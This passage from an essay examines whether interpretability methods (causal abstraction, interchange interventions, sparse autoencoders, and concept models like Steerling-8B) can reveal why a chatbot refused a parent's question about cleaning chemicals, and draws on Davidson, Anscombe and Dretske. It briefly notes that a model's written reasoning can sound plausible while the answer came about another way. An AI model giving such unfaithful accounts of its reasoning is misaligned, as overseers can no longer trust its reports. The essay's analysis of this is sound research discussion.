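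Models A and B have different reasons, rather than one reason with two mechanisms. An applicant with j = 2 and s = 6 gets 0 from model A and 4 from model B, so the outputs depend on different things, although no case in the data revealed this. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two models share a reason. Multiple realization requires that they would give the same output even in cases where the candidate reasons imply different ones, and the conflicting attributions that Brunet and colleagues found are often a sign that they would not.

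More recent work has found that the tools are unstable too. Sparse autoencoders break a finished model's activations into a list of simpler features. Madsen and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained from different random seeds produce different lists, and that partly random versions did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests, including tests that edit features to change the output. Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that explanations made after training do not uniquely determine the quantities they are meant to measure. Two investigators studying the same network could therefore disagree about the reasons behind an output.

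### Whether a fixed set of concepts removes the problem

Guide Labs' answer is to decide before training how a model's outputs will be explained. In Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues fix the library of concepts, the rule that concepts contribute additively to a score, and the blank token that stands for missing input. They say that different training runs would still produce different weights, but that every run would have the same interface for explaining its outputs.

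This solves part of the problem. Two sparse autoencoders may share no features to compare, whereas every run of Steerling-8B would have a "poisoning" variable. Each run would also learn when to activate that variable from the same labelled text, which should make the activations similar on similar text. Removing a word from the prompt would also mean the same thing to everyone.

But two models that share an interface can still produce different explanations. A concept's contribution depends on an embedding and word weights that each run learns separately. A second run could give the parent's refusal the same score of 9.0, but with 4.2 from "household chemicals" and 2.1 from "poisoning", and its panel would be as exact as the original. The lender's two models share a complete interface, with the same two variables and the same additive arithmetic, and they still contradict each other.

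The labels may also hide differences. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The variable might have that flaw in one run but not in another, even though the label is the same. Much of the model has no fixed labels. After the later stages of training, at most 32 labelled concepts and 128 unlabelled ones contribute to any token's score, and an unlabelled concept in one run has no set counterpart in another. The backbones can differ as well. A fixed interface therefore makes disagreements between models easier to detect, but it doesn't remove them.

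### An experiment on a network

A higher-level reason belongs in an explanation of a system's behaviour if changing the reason changes the behaviour, and if changing the underlying units while keeping the reason fixed makes little or no difference. It must also be possible to identify the reason without looking at the behaviour. Otherwise, "being in a state that leads to refusing" would always count as a reason for refusing.

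Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot refuses requests because it takes them to be dangerous. They need a rule for reading "dangerous" or "safe" from the chatbot's activations. To keep the rule independent of refusals, they could develop it on labelled news reports and stories, none of which contain requests to the chatbot. Then they take a request the chatbot refuses and overwrite the relevant activations with ones from many different "safe" texts. If the hypothesis is right, the chatbot should stop refusing almost every time.

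The researchers then overwrite the same activations with ones from other "dangerous" texts, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, such as texts about weapons, medicines and bleach. The reading stays at "dangerous" while the units beneath it change completely. If the chatbot still refuses, the details of those units are conditionally irrelevant to the refusal. If it refuses after 95 of 100 replacements about chemicals but only 40 of 100 about medicines, the topic matters even when the reading is fixed, and a better explanation would include both the topic and the reading. Some failures to refuse might only mean that the overwriting put the network in a state it could never reach by itself, so the researchers would also need to check that the chatbot still writes normally about other things.

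The same experiment could show whether two chatbots refuse for the same reason. Each would need its own rule for identifying "dangerous" in its internal activity, since the two networks have no units in common. If the reason is the same, the pattern of results should match, including on harmless requests that show the usual signs of danger and dangerous requests that lack them. But if researchers may use any rule, however complicated, they can make almost any network appear to follow almost any higher-level account.

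## Whether one mechanism fits many high-level accounts

Suppose one researcher thinks the chatbot refused the parent because it judged the question dangerous, and another thinks it refused because it judged the parent hostile. Each proposes a rule for reading the relevant thought from the chatbot's activations, and each rule passes every experiment they try. A complete record of the units would then support both reasons. To find out how often this could happen, researchers need to state exactly when a network follows a high-level account.

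### Translating and intervening

The usual statement comes from the theory of *causal abstraction*. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for interpretability research and hopes that it will keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's workings. The theory needs three ingredients:

1. a high-level model, which is a short list of variables with equations connecting them
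2. a map, τ, that translates each detailed state of the network into values of those variables
3. a rule that matches interventions on the network with interventions on the high-level model

The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention in a chosen set,

τ(network after the intervention) = high-level model after the matching intervention

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model.

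*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task that the psychologist David Premack described in 1983. A participant sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the pictures in each pair are related in the same way. Two diamonds followed by two smiling faces get a "yes", because the pictures within each pair match. A diamond and a circle followed by a smile and a frown also get a "yes", because the pictures within each pair differ. Two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown get a "no". Chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

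The obvious way to solve it has three variables:

B₁ = whether the first pair is alike

B₂ = whether the second pair is alike

C = whether B₁ and B₂ are equal

A small network receives the pictures as numbers. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first pair. Both activations are zero if the pictures match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. The map can therefore set B₁ to "yes" when the two activations are equal and "no" otherwise. Two more neurons do the same for B₂.

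To test the map, an engineer runs the network on an input with two matching pairs, so the answer is "yes". She then runs it on an input whose second pair doesn't match, and copies the activations of the two B₂ neurons from that run into the original one. In the high-level model, changing B₂ to "no" while B₁ stays at "yes" changes C to "no", so the network's answer should change too. Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the high-level model's.

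Trained networks rarely match a high-level account this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who trained a network on this task found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂, but did find a match after rotating the activation space so that each new axis was a mixture of neurons. In practice, a computer searches for suitable axes by adjusting them until the swaps give the required answers. It therefore matters which maps the search may consider.

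### A circuit that never computes B₂

Geiger and colleagues compare the three-variable procedure, here called the pairwise circuit, with another, here called the shortcut circuit. The shortcut circuit stores whether the first pair is alike (D₁) and the final answer (D₂), which it works out directly from all four pictures. It outputs a copy of D₂. No part of it records whether the second pair is alike.

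Anyone can still recover that fact by comparing the two stored values.

| First pair alike | Second pair alike | D₁ | D₂ | D₁ and D₂ equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes | No |

The last column is the same as the second. If D₁ is "yes", the final answer equals B₂, and if D₁ is "no", the final answer is the opposite of B₂. Either way, D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair is alike.

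Suppose the map translates D₁ as B₁, and "D₁ and D₂ are equal" as B₂. An engineer can then change only B₂ by flipping D₂, or only B₁ by flipping both D₁ and D₂. In each case the output changes just as it would in the pairwise circuit, so under this translation the shortcut circuit implements the pairwise one. To hold B₁ at "no" for *every* input, she has to fix D₁ at "no" and also replace the mechanism that computes D₂ with one that gives "yes" exactly when the second pair differs.

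Many people will feel that this is cheating, and a simple experiment supports this view. If the engineer overwrites only D₁, the output never changes, because no later part of the circuit uses D₁. Overwriting B₁ in the pairwise circuit, however, always changes the output. The circuits match only if the investigator is allowed to decide which combinations of changes count as a single intervention.

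*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under matching interventions does not show where in the system each high-level variable is located. A stricter definition requires each variable to have its own separate group of parts. The shortcut circuit fails this definition as built, because D₁ helps determine both B₁ and B₂, and it passes only after translation. But banning translation would also exclude the trained network that needed a rotation. Geiger and colleagues accept that the shortcut circuit implements the pairwise one in a minimal sense, but deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

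### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, the test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that five assumptions hold:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
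- In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values that some input, possibly combined with earlier interventions of the same kind, would produce.

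The proof works because each layer still contains all the information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can calculate any variable of any algorithm from the layer's activations. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered variables back into activations. The third assumption ensures that some activations make the rest of the network give the required output, and the map can produce those. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

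Most of the assumptions are mild. The researchers proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second assumption, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find the map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could. They trained small networks on the task with two pairs and tried maps of increasing flexibility. With rotations, the pairwise procedure fitted the early layers but did much worse in the third. With a map that was itself a neural network, the procedure fitted every layer almost perfectly. A flexible map also reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. One algorithm, which begins by copying the first picture, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their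 flexible map was too small for it.

They then turned to Pythia, a family of open language models. In the task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, which should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks one. The two smallest models they tested, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learned the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly in untrained models of every size. A model with 410 million parameters began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start. An untrained model has no procedure for working out who receives something, so the map itself must have produced the match.

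The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, as did John Searle a few years later. They argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any object carries out almost any computation. A rock passes through physical states, for example, and someone could label those states as the successive steps of any program. David Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if the system's parts are causally related in the same way as the program's parts, including in situations that never arise. Labeling a rock's states does not meet that requirement. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem is a stronger triviality argument than the older ones, because the network does meet causal requirements of this sort. Adding such requirements to the definition therefore doesn't solve the problem unless something also limits the map.

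The two researchers who disagree about the parent are in this position. Suppose "it took the question to be dangerous" and "it took the parent to be hostile" both belong to algorithms that refuse the same requests as the chatbot. With unlimited maps, each researcher can in principle find her variable in the network, and every swap will have the result she predicted.

### Counting the accounts of one small network

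*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the problem arises only with extravagant maps, using networks small enough for a computer to check every possibility. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons, and one output, trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the inputs is true.

First they ran each of the network's circuits with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations and with the interpretation of the neurons before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

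Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Within the depth they allowed, 56 logical formulas compute "exclusive or", including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested just two formulas on this network and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each formula. So the network did not determine which algorithm it was running or where. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that a given network and high-level model can have more than one valid map between them.

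One neuron can support several interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If the investigator counts anything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron is an OR gate. If she counts only values above 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both interpretations are accurate, and the fuller description, that the neuron adds its inputs, covers both. Many of the 45,543 accounts may therefore be compatible, partial descriptions of the same mechanism. This doesn't apply to accounts that place the same step in different neurons or give it a different role in producing the output.

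As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks for which they found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the count, but only up to about four functions. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

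These are toy networks, and a function with four possible inputs provides very little evidence. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This suggests that a larger network does not remove the problem, though this one is far from a language model. More generally, Joshi and colleagues say that evidence identifies a class of explanations that the available experiments cannot tell apart. Nobody has shown that this class is small for any large model.

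Méloux and colleagues suggest that if several accounts predict and control the network equally well, it may not matter which one a researcher uses. Physicists likewise choose freely between two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. This pragmatic view is reasonable for an engineer. It is less satisfying for the parent, who wants to know whether the chatbot took them for a poisoner and will not be content to hear that this is one of several equally useful descriptions.

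### Random features that pass the tests

The same doubt applies to the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a trained model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%.

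Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted. One version had fixed random feature directions. In another, fixed random numbers largely determined which texts activated each feature. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, started with random directions and could move each only slightly.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched the ordinary one. It scored 0.87 against the ordinary version's 0.90 on whether a language model could describe what activates a feature, and 0.69 against 0.72 on whether single features picked out concepts such as sentiment. It scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing, where a successful edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French.

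In the soft-frozen version, each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from where it started. That leaves plenty of room for learning in a space with more than two thousand dimensions, so "random" is too strong a word for these directions. The versions with fully fixed parts did worse on several tests, scoring roughly 0.6 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The criticism is serious for anyone looking for reasons among a model's features, because even a successful edit is weak evidence that the model uses those features.

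### Allowing only linear maps

The most popular remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate, stretch and mix directions in activation space but cannot perform complex calculations. Some independent support comes from the repeated finding, described in *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), that concepts behave roughly like directions. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" is nearly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", although the match is rarely perfect. In the experiments on the names task, linear maps also became more accurate as the Pythia model learned the task, whereas the most flexible maps did equally well before and after.

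Linear maps might miss some information, since researchers have found small networks that store it in clearly nonlinear ways. But Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. The more pressing worry is that linear maps may still be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reported that linear maps can connect two directions that are unrelated when the model runs normally.

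A simplified version of their main example shows how. Suppose that a network adds two-digit numbers. One direction, d, is 1 if adding the last digits means carrying a one and 0 if it doesn't, but the network makes no use of d. An unrelated direction, s, is normally 0, and raising it by 1 adds ten to the answer. An investigator now chooses new variables:

p = d

q = s − d

This linear map is reversible, since d = p and s = q + p. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry, so d = 1, s = 0, p = 1 and q = −1. The investigator replaces p with its value from 18 + 11, which is 0, and leaves q unchanged. Translating back gives d = 0 and s = −1, so the answer drops from 91 to 81. This is what should happen if p were the network's carry variable, but the network never uses p to carry anything.

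The researchers found such a "parasite feature" in Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They could not locate a carry variable using rotations alone, but they could when they followed the rotations with a linear map on just two dimensions. Deleting those two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model did not depend on the supposed variable, though it is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The researchers could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible account of addition would predict.

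In a Pythia model, they even "found" an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They proved that a linear map can create such features whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. Requiring the map to be linear therefore rules out some accounts but doesn't show that the remaining ones are correct.

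### Variables native to the system

Another remedy is to accept only variables that the system itself uses, which Geiger and colleagues call *native*. They note that interventionism alone doesn't justify this preference, because even an artificial variable can give an investigator perfect control.

Trained networks spread information over many neurons, so "native" can't just mean "a single neuron". Deletion is a better test, and it exposed the parasite in the addition experiment. But it would not expose B₂ in the shortcut circuit. Forcing B₂ to a constant value means altering D₂, which would make the circuit's answers worse because they depend on D₂.

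The order of events counts against B₂ there. B₂ can't be read from the stored values until D₂ exists, and D₂ is the answer, so B₂ can't have been a step toward it. The same check is useful for a chatbot. If researchers can read "this person is hostile" from the activations only after the decision to refuse is present, and only by using that decision, then the refusal wasn't based on what they found. The check is hard to apply to a large network because a decision may form gradually over many layers.

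### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues emphasize generalization most. People usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after more training, rather than explain one fixed list of answers. A good account should help them predict this.

Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces. If she follows the pairwise procedure and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, then whatever corresponds to B₂ in her mind does not represent sameness in general. Researchers have had some success making such predictions about language models. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would do on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price falls within a range when the currency changes from Canadian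 dollars to Turkish lira.

The requirement also exposes some of the weakest accounts. In the names task, the flexible map worked on new sentences with familiar names, but Sutter and colleagues found that its accuracy was low on names absent from its training data. If the map had found a real procedure for choosing between two people, its accuracy should not have depended on their names.

The new cases have to differ from the old ones in ways that the proposed account treats as irrelevant, because the parasite features passed the test on fresh examples of the same kind. The investigator also has to fix the map before seeing the new cases. For the chatbot, she might learn to read "dangerous" using English texts about chemicals, then predict what swaps will do when it handles Turkish requests about electrical wiring. An account that passed many such tests would deserve a good deal of confidence.

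Even so, generalization cannot separate accounts that agree about every input. The pairwise and shortcut circuits give the same answer for all sixteen settings of their four inputs, so no set of pictures can distinguish them. That requires examining how they work, for example by overwriting D₁. Generalization is the best filter of the three remedies because it is closest to what people want from an explanation, but it is most effective when combined with evidence about which parts the system uses and when.

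### Variables fixed in advance

A model like Steerling-8B avoids part of this problem. Madsen and colleagues fixed its concepts before training, so an investigator can look up the value of "poisoning" without searching for a map.

Steerling-8B's design also prevents parasites at the last step, because a concept's activation is connected to the scores of words in every run. In the addition example, the direction that detected a carry had no connection to the direction that changed the answer until an investigator supplied one.

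Specifying the equation as well as the variables rules out some rival accounts. Removing either "poisoning" or "household chemicals" from the parent's panel would have produced the helpful answer. The chatbot might refuse only if both concepts are present, or it might add up signs of danger and refuse when they outweigh the case for answering. Removing one unit at a time could not distinguish these explanations, but the arithmetic favours the second. With "household chemicals" at zero and the activation of "poisoning" raised from 0.73 to 0.9, "Sorry" would score about 7.9 and "Never" 7.5, so the chatbot would still refuse.

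These advantages don't extend to the backbone, which feeds the concept module. The theorem about unlimited maps still applies there. The backbone may have activated "poisoning" because it detected a dangerous mixture, or because it detected something suspicious about the person asking. To decide between these explanations, a researcher has to propose variables, search for a map and defend it against rivals, as with any other language model.

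Sparse transformers like OpenAI's help somewhat here, because a missing connection can rule out an account. If D₁ has no connection to the output, the shortcut circuit does not use it. But Méloux and colleagues found thousands of accounts for tiny networks that were completely open to inspection, so few parts and a full wiring diagram do not guarantee a unique account.

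## The view that a reason needs content as well as a causal role

The researchers who disagree about whether the chatbot found the question dangerous or the parent hostile could agree about every weight and activation. They disagree over what some state inside the chatbot was *about*. This matters to philosophers who follow Donald Davidson, because they think a state that causes an action gives the agent's reason only if it also has the right content.

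### Davidson's two requirements

Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that a reason explains an action both by causing it and by showing what the agent saw in it. Such a reason combines a belief with a desire or some other favourable attitude. Someone who flips a switch to light a room wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. Anyone who knows both facts can see why flipping the switch seemed worth doing.

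Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons make sense of actions without causing them. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it *for* that reason. A manager might need to cut costs and also dislike one of her employees. Either would make sense of her firing him. If she fired him out of dislike and not to save money, the difference seems to be that her dislike, rather than the need to cut costs, caused her to act.

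The chatbot's refusal, too, could reflect a company rule about chemicals or a suspicion about the parent. Causal evidence could show which of these produced the refusal, but only after someone has established which internal states concern the rule and which concern the parent.

### The climber who loses his grip

Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", Davidson described a case that his own two requirements don't rule out. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, but he didn't let go for a reason, or even intentionally. Davidson concluded that the attitudes must cause the action in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

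A complete causal trace would not be enough to establish whether the climber let go for a reason. The trace would run unbroken from his thoughts to his hand whether or not he let go deliberately, and it would not contain an extra event in either case that made it the right kind of causal chain.

A more promising approach is to ask how the movement depends on the content of the climber's thoughts. A climber who is letting go deliberately will tighten his grip again if he learns that the rope is also tied to his own harness, because letting go would no longer free him. A movement caused by panic would not respond to such details. An interventionist can welcome this test, since it consists of what-if questions. But choosing the right questions requires knowing what the climber wanted and believed.

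The same thing could happen in a network. Suppose a state in the chatbot's backbone is about the danger of toxic gas. In one network, later layers use this state to identify harmful answers. In another, the state is so strong that it disrupts the rest of the computation, and the network defaults to its most common opening, "Sorry". An engineer could replace the state with an equally strong one about a harmless mixture. If the network still refused, the content of the original state would have had nothing to do with the refusal.

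### Anscombe and the point of an action

Elizabeth Anscombe, one of the philosophers Davidson was answering, held in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in a certain sense, as a question about the action's point. Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is pumping to fill a house's water tank with contaminated water, and he is filling the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" describes his action in terms of a wider aim, without mentioning the event that set his arm in motion.

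Anscombe contrasted this with someone who knocks a cup off a table and explains that a face at the window made them jump. The explanation gives a mental cause but not a purpose. On her view, the parent's panel is the same kind of explanation. It lists "poisoning" and "household chemicals" side by side but doesn't show that the chatbot refused *in order to* prevent anything.

People can usually say what they are doing and why without observing themselves. A chatbot can answer the question too, but Madsen and colleagues review evidence that a language model's written reasoning can be plausible even when the model reached its answer in another way. Davidson's challenge is therefore especially pressing for chatbots, since a chatbot's answer can fit its behaviour even if the aim it mentions had no influence. Anscombe gives a good account of what an answer to the parent should look like, but finding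 the correct answer still requires evidence about causes.

### What set the behaviour off, and what set the system up

A state can have content and cause an action without its content having anything to do with the effect. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of their pitch and loudness, and it would still break if they meant something else or nothing. The "poisoning" unit seems similar. It adds 4.2 to the score of "Sorry" because of a multiplication, and the result would be the same whatever the unit was about.

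Dretske's solution relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* sets off a piece of behaviour, while a *structuring cause* explains why the system responds to that trigger in that way. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and switches on the furnace. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is someone's having connected the strip to the furnace rather than to some other device.

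In an animal, learning can do the electrician's job. Suppose a state in a bird's brain tends to occur when a certain bitter insect is nearby. If avoiding the insect benefits the bird, learning strengthens the connection between that state and avoidance *because* the state indicates the insect. What the state indicates then helps explain why it causes avoidance, whereas the meaning of the soprano's words doesn't explain why they break the glass.

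The parent's panel shows what triggered the refusal. The word "poisoning" raises the score of "Sorry" because of how the model was trained. Two training penalties shape each labelled unit in Steerling-8B. One applies when the unit's activation doesn't match the labels on a passage, and it shapes what the unit responds to. The other applies when the model fails to predict missing words, and it shapes which words the unit makes more likely. Madsen and colleagues note that no part of the training directly connects a concept's embedding to words that express the concept. Any such connection comes from the two penalties acting together.

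The "poisoning" unit may have come to favour "Sorry" because refusals in the training data often followed requests for poisons. Its effect would then depend on what it indicates, as Dretske requires. But the arithmetic would be the same if refusals had instead followed a certain style of question for which the unit also happened to be active.

A researcher could test this by training a smaller model on data without those refusals and checking whether the connection still formed. Steerling-8B's similarity search of the training data cannot replace such an experiment. Madsen and colleagues say the standard calculation of how a model would differ without a given passage is intractable at their scale.

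A 1987 thought experiment by Davidson illustrates an awkward consequence of Dretske's account. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate behaves just as he would, but Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because it has no history. Similarly, a file of random numbers that happened to match Steerling-8B's weights would give the same panel for every prompt, yet on Dretske's view its units would not be about anything. Critics find this hard to accept. But if Dretske is right, a record of a model's units cannot by itself establish what they are about, because the two files would produce identical records.

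### Three requirements for representation

Researchers need more specific requirements to test whether a unit is about something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three.

| Requirement | What it means for "poisoning" | What the architecture guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The unit's activation carries information about whether the text concerns poisoning | Nothing, although training encourages it |
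| Use | The model uses that information to perform its task | That the unit affects the scores, but not that it does so by way of information about poisoning |
| Misrepresentation | The unit can be wrong about whether the text concerns poisoning | Nothing, because the arithmetic contains no standard of correctness |

The guarantee therefore partly meets one of the three requirements. It shows more about whether information is used than decoding that information from an ordinary model's activations would. But a unit could carry information about poisoning and still affect the output only because of other information it carries.

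The third requirement is the most contentious. Geiger and colleagues explain it with the task of judging whether two pairs of pictures are related in the same way. If the variable for the second pair has the value "different" when both faces are smiling, the answer is wrong, and it is natural to say that the variable misrepresented the faces.

Errors are harder to identify in a trained network. Suppose a network handles every pair of pictures correctly except one, which it treats as alike although the pictures differ. An investigator could say the network misrepresents that pair, or that its variable stands for a slightly different relation, "alike, or this particular pair", and is never wrong. The second description matches the network perfectly, so to find an error she has to prefer a description that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that she might be justified if the first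 description is simpler, or if the larger system treats the answer as a mistake and tends to correct it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions very close to Harding's first two but doesn't require that misrepresentation be possible. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation doesn't need to include the possibility of error. This may be right for a researcher who only wants to know whether a model uses some information. But the parent wants to know whether the chatbot was wrong about them, and that question makes sense only if the chatbot can be mistaken.

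A model trained on labels has an advantage here, because the labels supply a standard for judging its units. If the "poisoning" unit is active on a passage without that label, it has made a mistake by that standard. But another model assigned the labels, and if that model tends to apply "poisoning" to any text about bleach, a unit that does the same is correct by the standard of its training even when it is wrong by the ordinary meaning of "poisoning".

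A topic is also different from a reason. Steerling-8B's labels cover themes, tones and other things a reader could recognise in a passage. The question about cleaning products does concern poisoning, since the parent wants to avoid it. If the unit means "this text concerns poisoning", it was correctly active. The parent fears that the system had a different thought, "this person wants to poison someone", which can be true or false of the parent. A bare topic is not a consideration of that kind, as a motivating reason must be. Even an accurate label could therefore leave the parent's question unanswered.

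### What people thought of the labels

Guide Labs tested its labels on people because a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of words. In the first phase of the study, people saw only the words most characteristic of a concept, which the researchers ranked by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

A lift of 10 means a word is ten times as common in passages tagged with the concept as in passages generally. Nine people wrote names for such lists and rated how clearly each list pointed to one recognisable idea. They gave 303 responses across 100 concepts, rating the idea recognisable in 55% of them, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%.

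The library's names outscored those written by people in the second phase, which covered 34 of the concepts and used eight raters who didn't know where the names came from. The library's lead was bigger when people had found the list clear in the first phase. This suggests that the language model was naming a real pattern and not just writing well. But 34 concepts is about 0.1% of the library, and Madsen and colleagues say the study doesn't certify every concept individually.

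Good concept names are useful only if they are attached to the right passages. The smaller model that labelled the training corpus did less well at this. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate 4.9 million of the smaller model's labels, on passages kept out of that model's training, from 1 (concept absent) to 5 (concept central). The average was 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present". People who rated samples from earlier stages of the work gave scores about 0.4 higher than the language model did, so the true average may be somewhat higher. Even so, Steerling-8B learned "poisoning" partly from passages that only touched on it.

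### Concept leakage

In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits to show how a unit can carry information that its label doesn't describe. Their model had to judge whether a digit was odd or even from just two estimates, the probability that it was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. For any other digit, the correct value of both is zero, which doesn't indicate whether the digit is odd or even. The model could still judge those digits clearly better than chance, because small differences between its estimates carried information about the digit's shape.

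The same year, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of a bird photograph influenced a bottleneck model's concepts. The concepts often didn't correspond to the relevant part of the picture, so an estimate of wing colour might not depend mainly on the wing. Their evidence came from saliency methods, some of which are unreliable. But the result fits the digit experiment, because a model can often infer one feature of a bird from others that tend to accompany it.

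Later researchers looked for the causes of leakage and ways to measure it. In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues traced it to lists of concepts that omit something the task requires, and to models that estimate each concept separately even though the concepts are related. In 2023, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed a measure that compares how well each learned concept predicts the labels of the others with how well the true labels predict one another. Only the excess counts as a fault, because some concepts are related in reality, as wing colour and tail colour are in birds.

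Early in training, Steerling-8B's designers replaced the model's concept estimates with the correct labels, so the model couldn't use the estimates to pass on extra information. They did this less often as training went on, so the pressure to predict words could again affect the estimates. They also discouraged the labelled and unlabelled channels from duplicating each other, but this doesn't stop one labelled unit from carrying two kinds of information.

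The labels themselves also leave room for leakage, because each applies to a whole passage. For a passage of n tokens, training compares the label with

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

where each k is the concept's activation at one token that the model is learning to fill in. In a passage with three such tokens, activations of 0.9, 0 and 0 give 0.9, and so do activations of 0, 0 and 0.9. The label is equally satisfied either way, so the model is free to use the position of the activation to convey something else.

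### Exact figures under the wrong name

Madsen and colleagues' "sports" unit also carries information about gender. Suppose that its activation is 0.9 in reports of men's matches and 0.6 in reports of women's, and that it contributes twice its activation to the score of "he". The panel shows "sports: 1.8" for a men's match and "sports: 1.2" for a women's match. Both figures are exact, but the difference of 0.6 reflects only gender, which the panel doesn't list.

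The parent's panel could have the same fault. Suppose that many of the training passages labelled "poisoning" were crime stories, so that the unit responds to signs of criminal intent as well as to the topic. Suppose also that the topic alone would have given it an activation of 0.4, and that something in the parent's wording raised this to 0.73. The chatbot refuses only if the activation is above about 0.47. At 0.4, "Sorry" would have scored 7.1, less than the 7.5 for "Never", and the parent would have received an answer. The contribution of 4.2 would be exact, and "poisoning" would be a reasonable name for the unit. But the parent wanted to know why the chatbot refused, and the panel would not show that the refusal depended on apparent signs of criminal intent in the wording.

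Finding this fault requires evidence other than a check of the arithmetic. A researcher could write pairs of texts on the same topic, one innocent and one sinister, and see whether the unit's activation differs between them. She could then test whether that difference affects the reply. The architecture makes the second test easy, at least for effects on the next token.

### Reason explanations for AI

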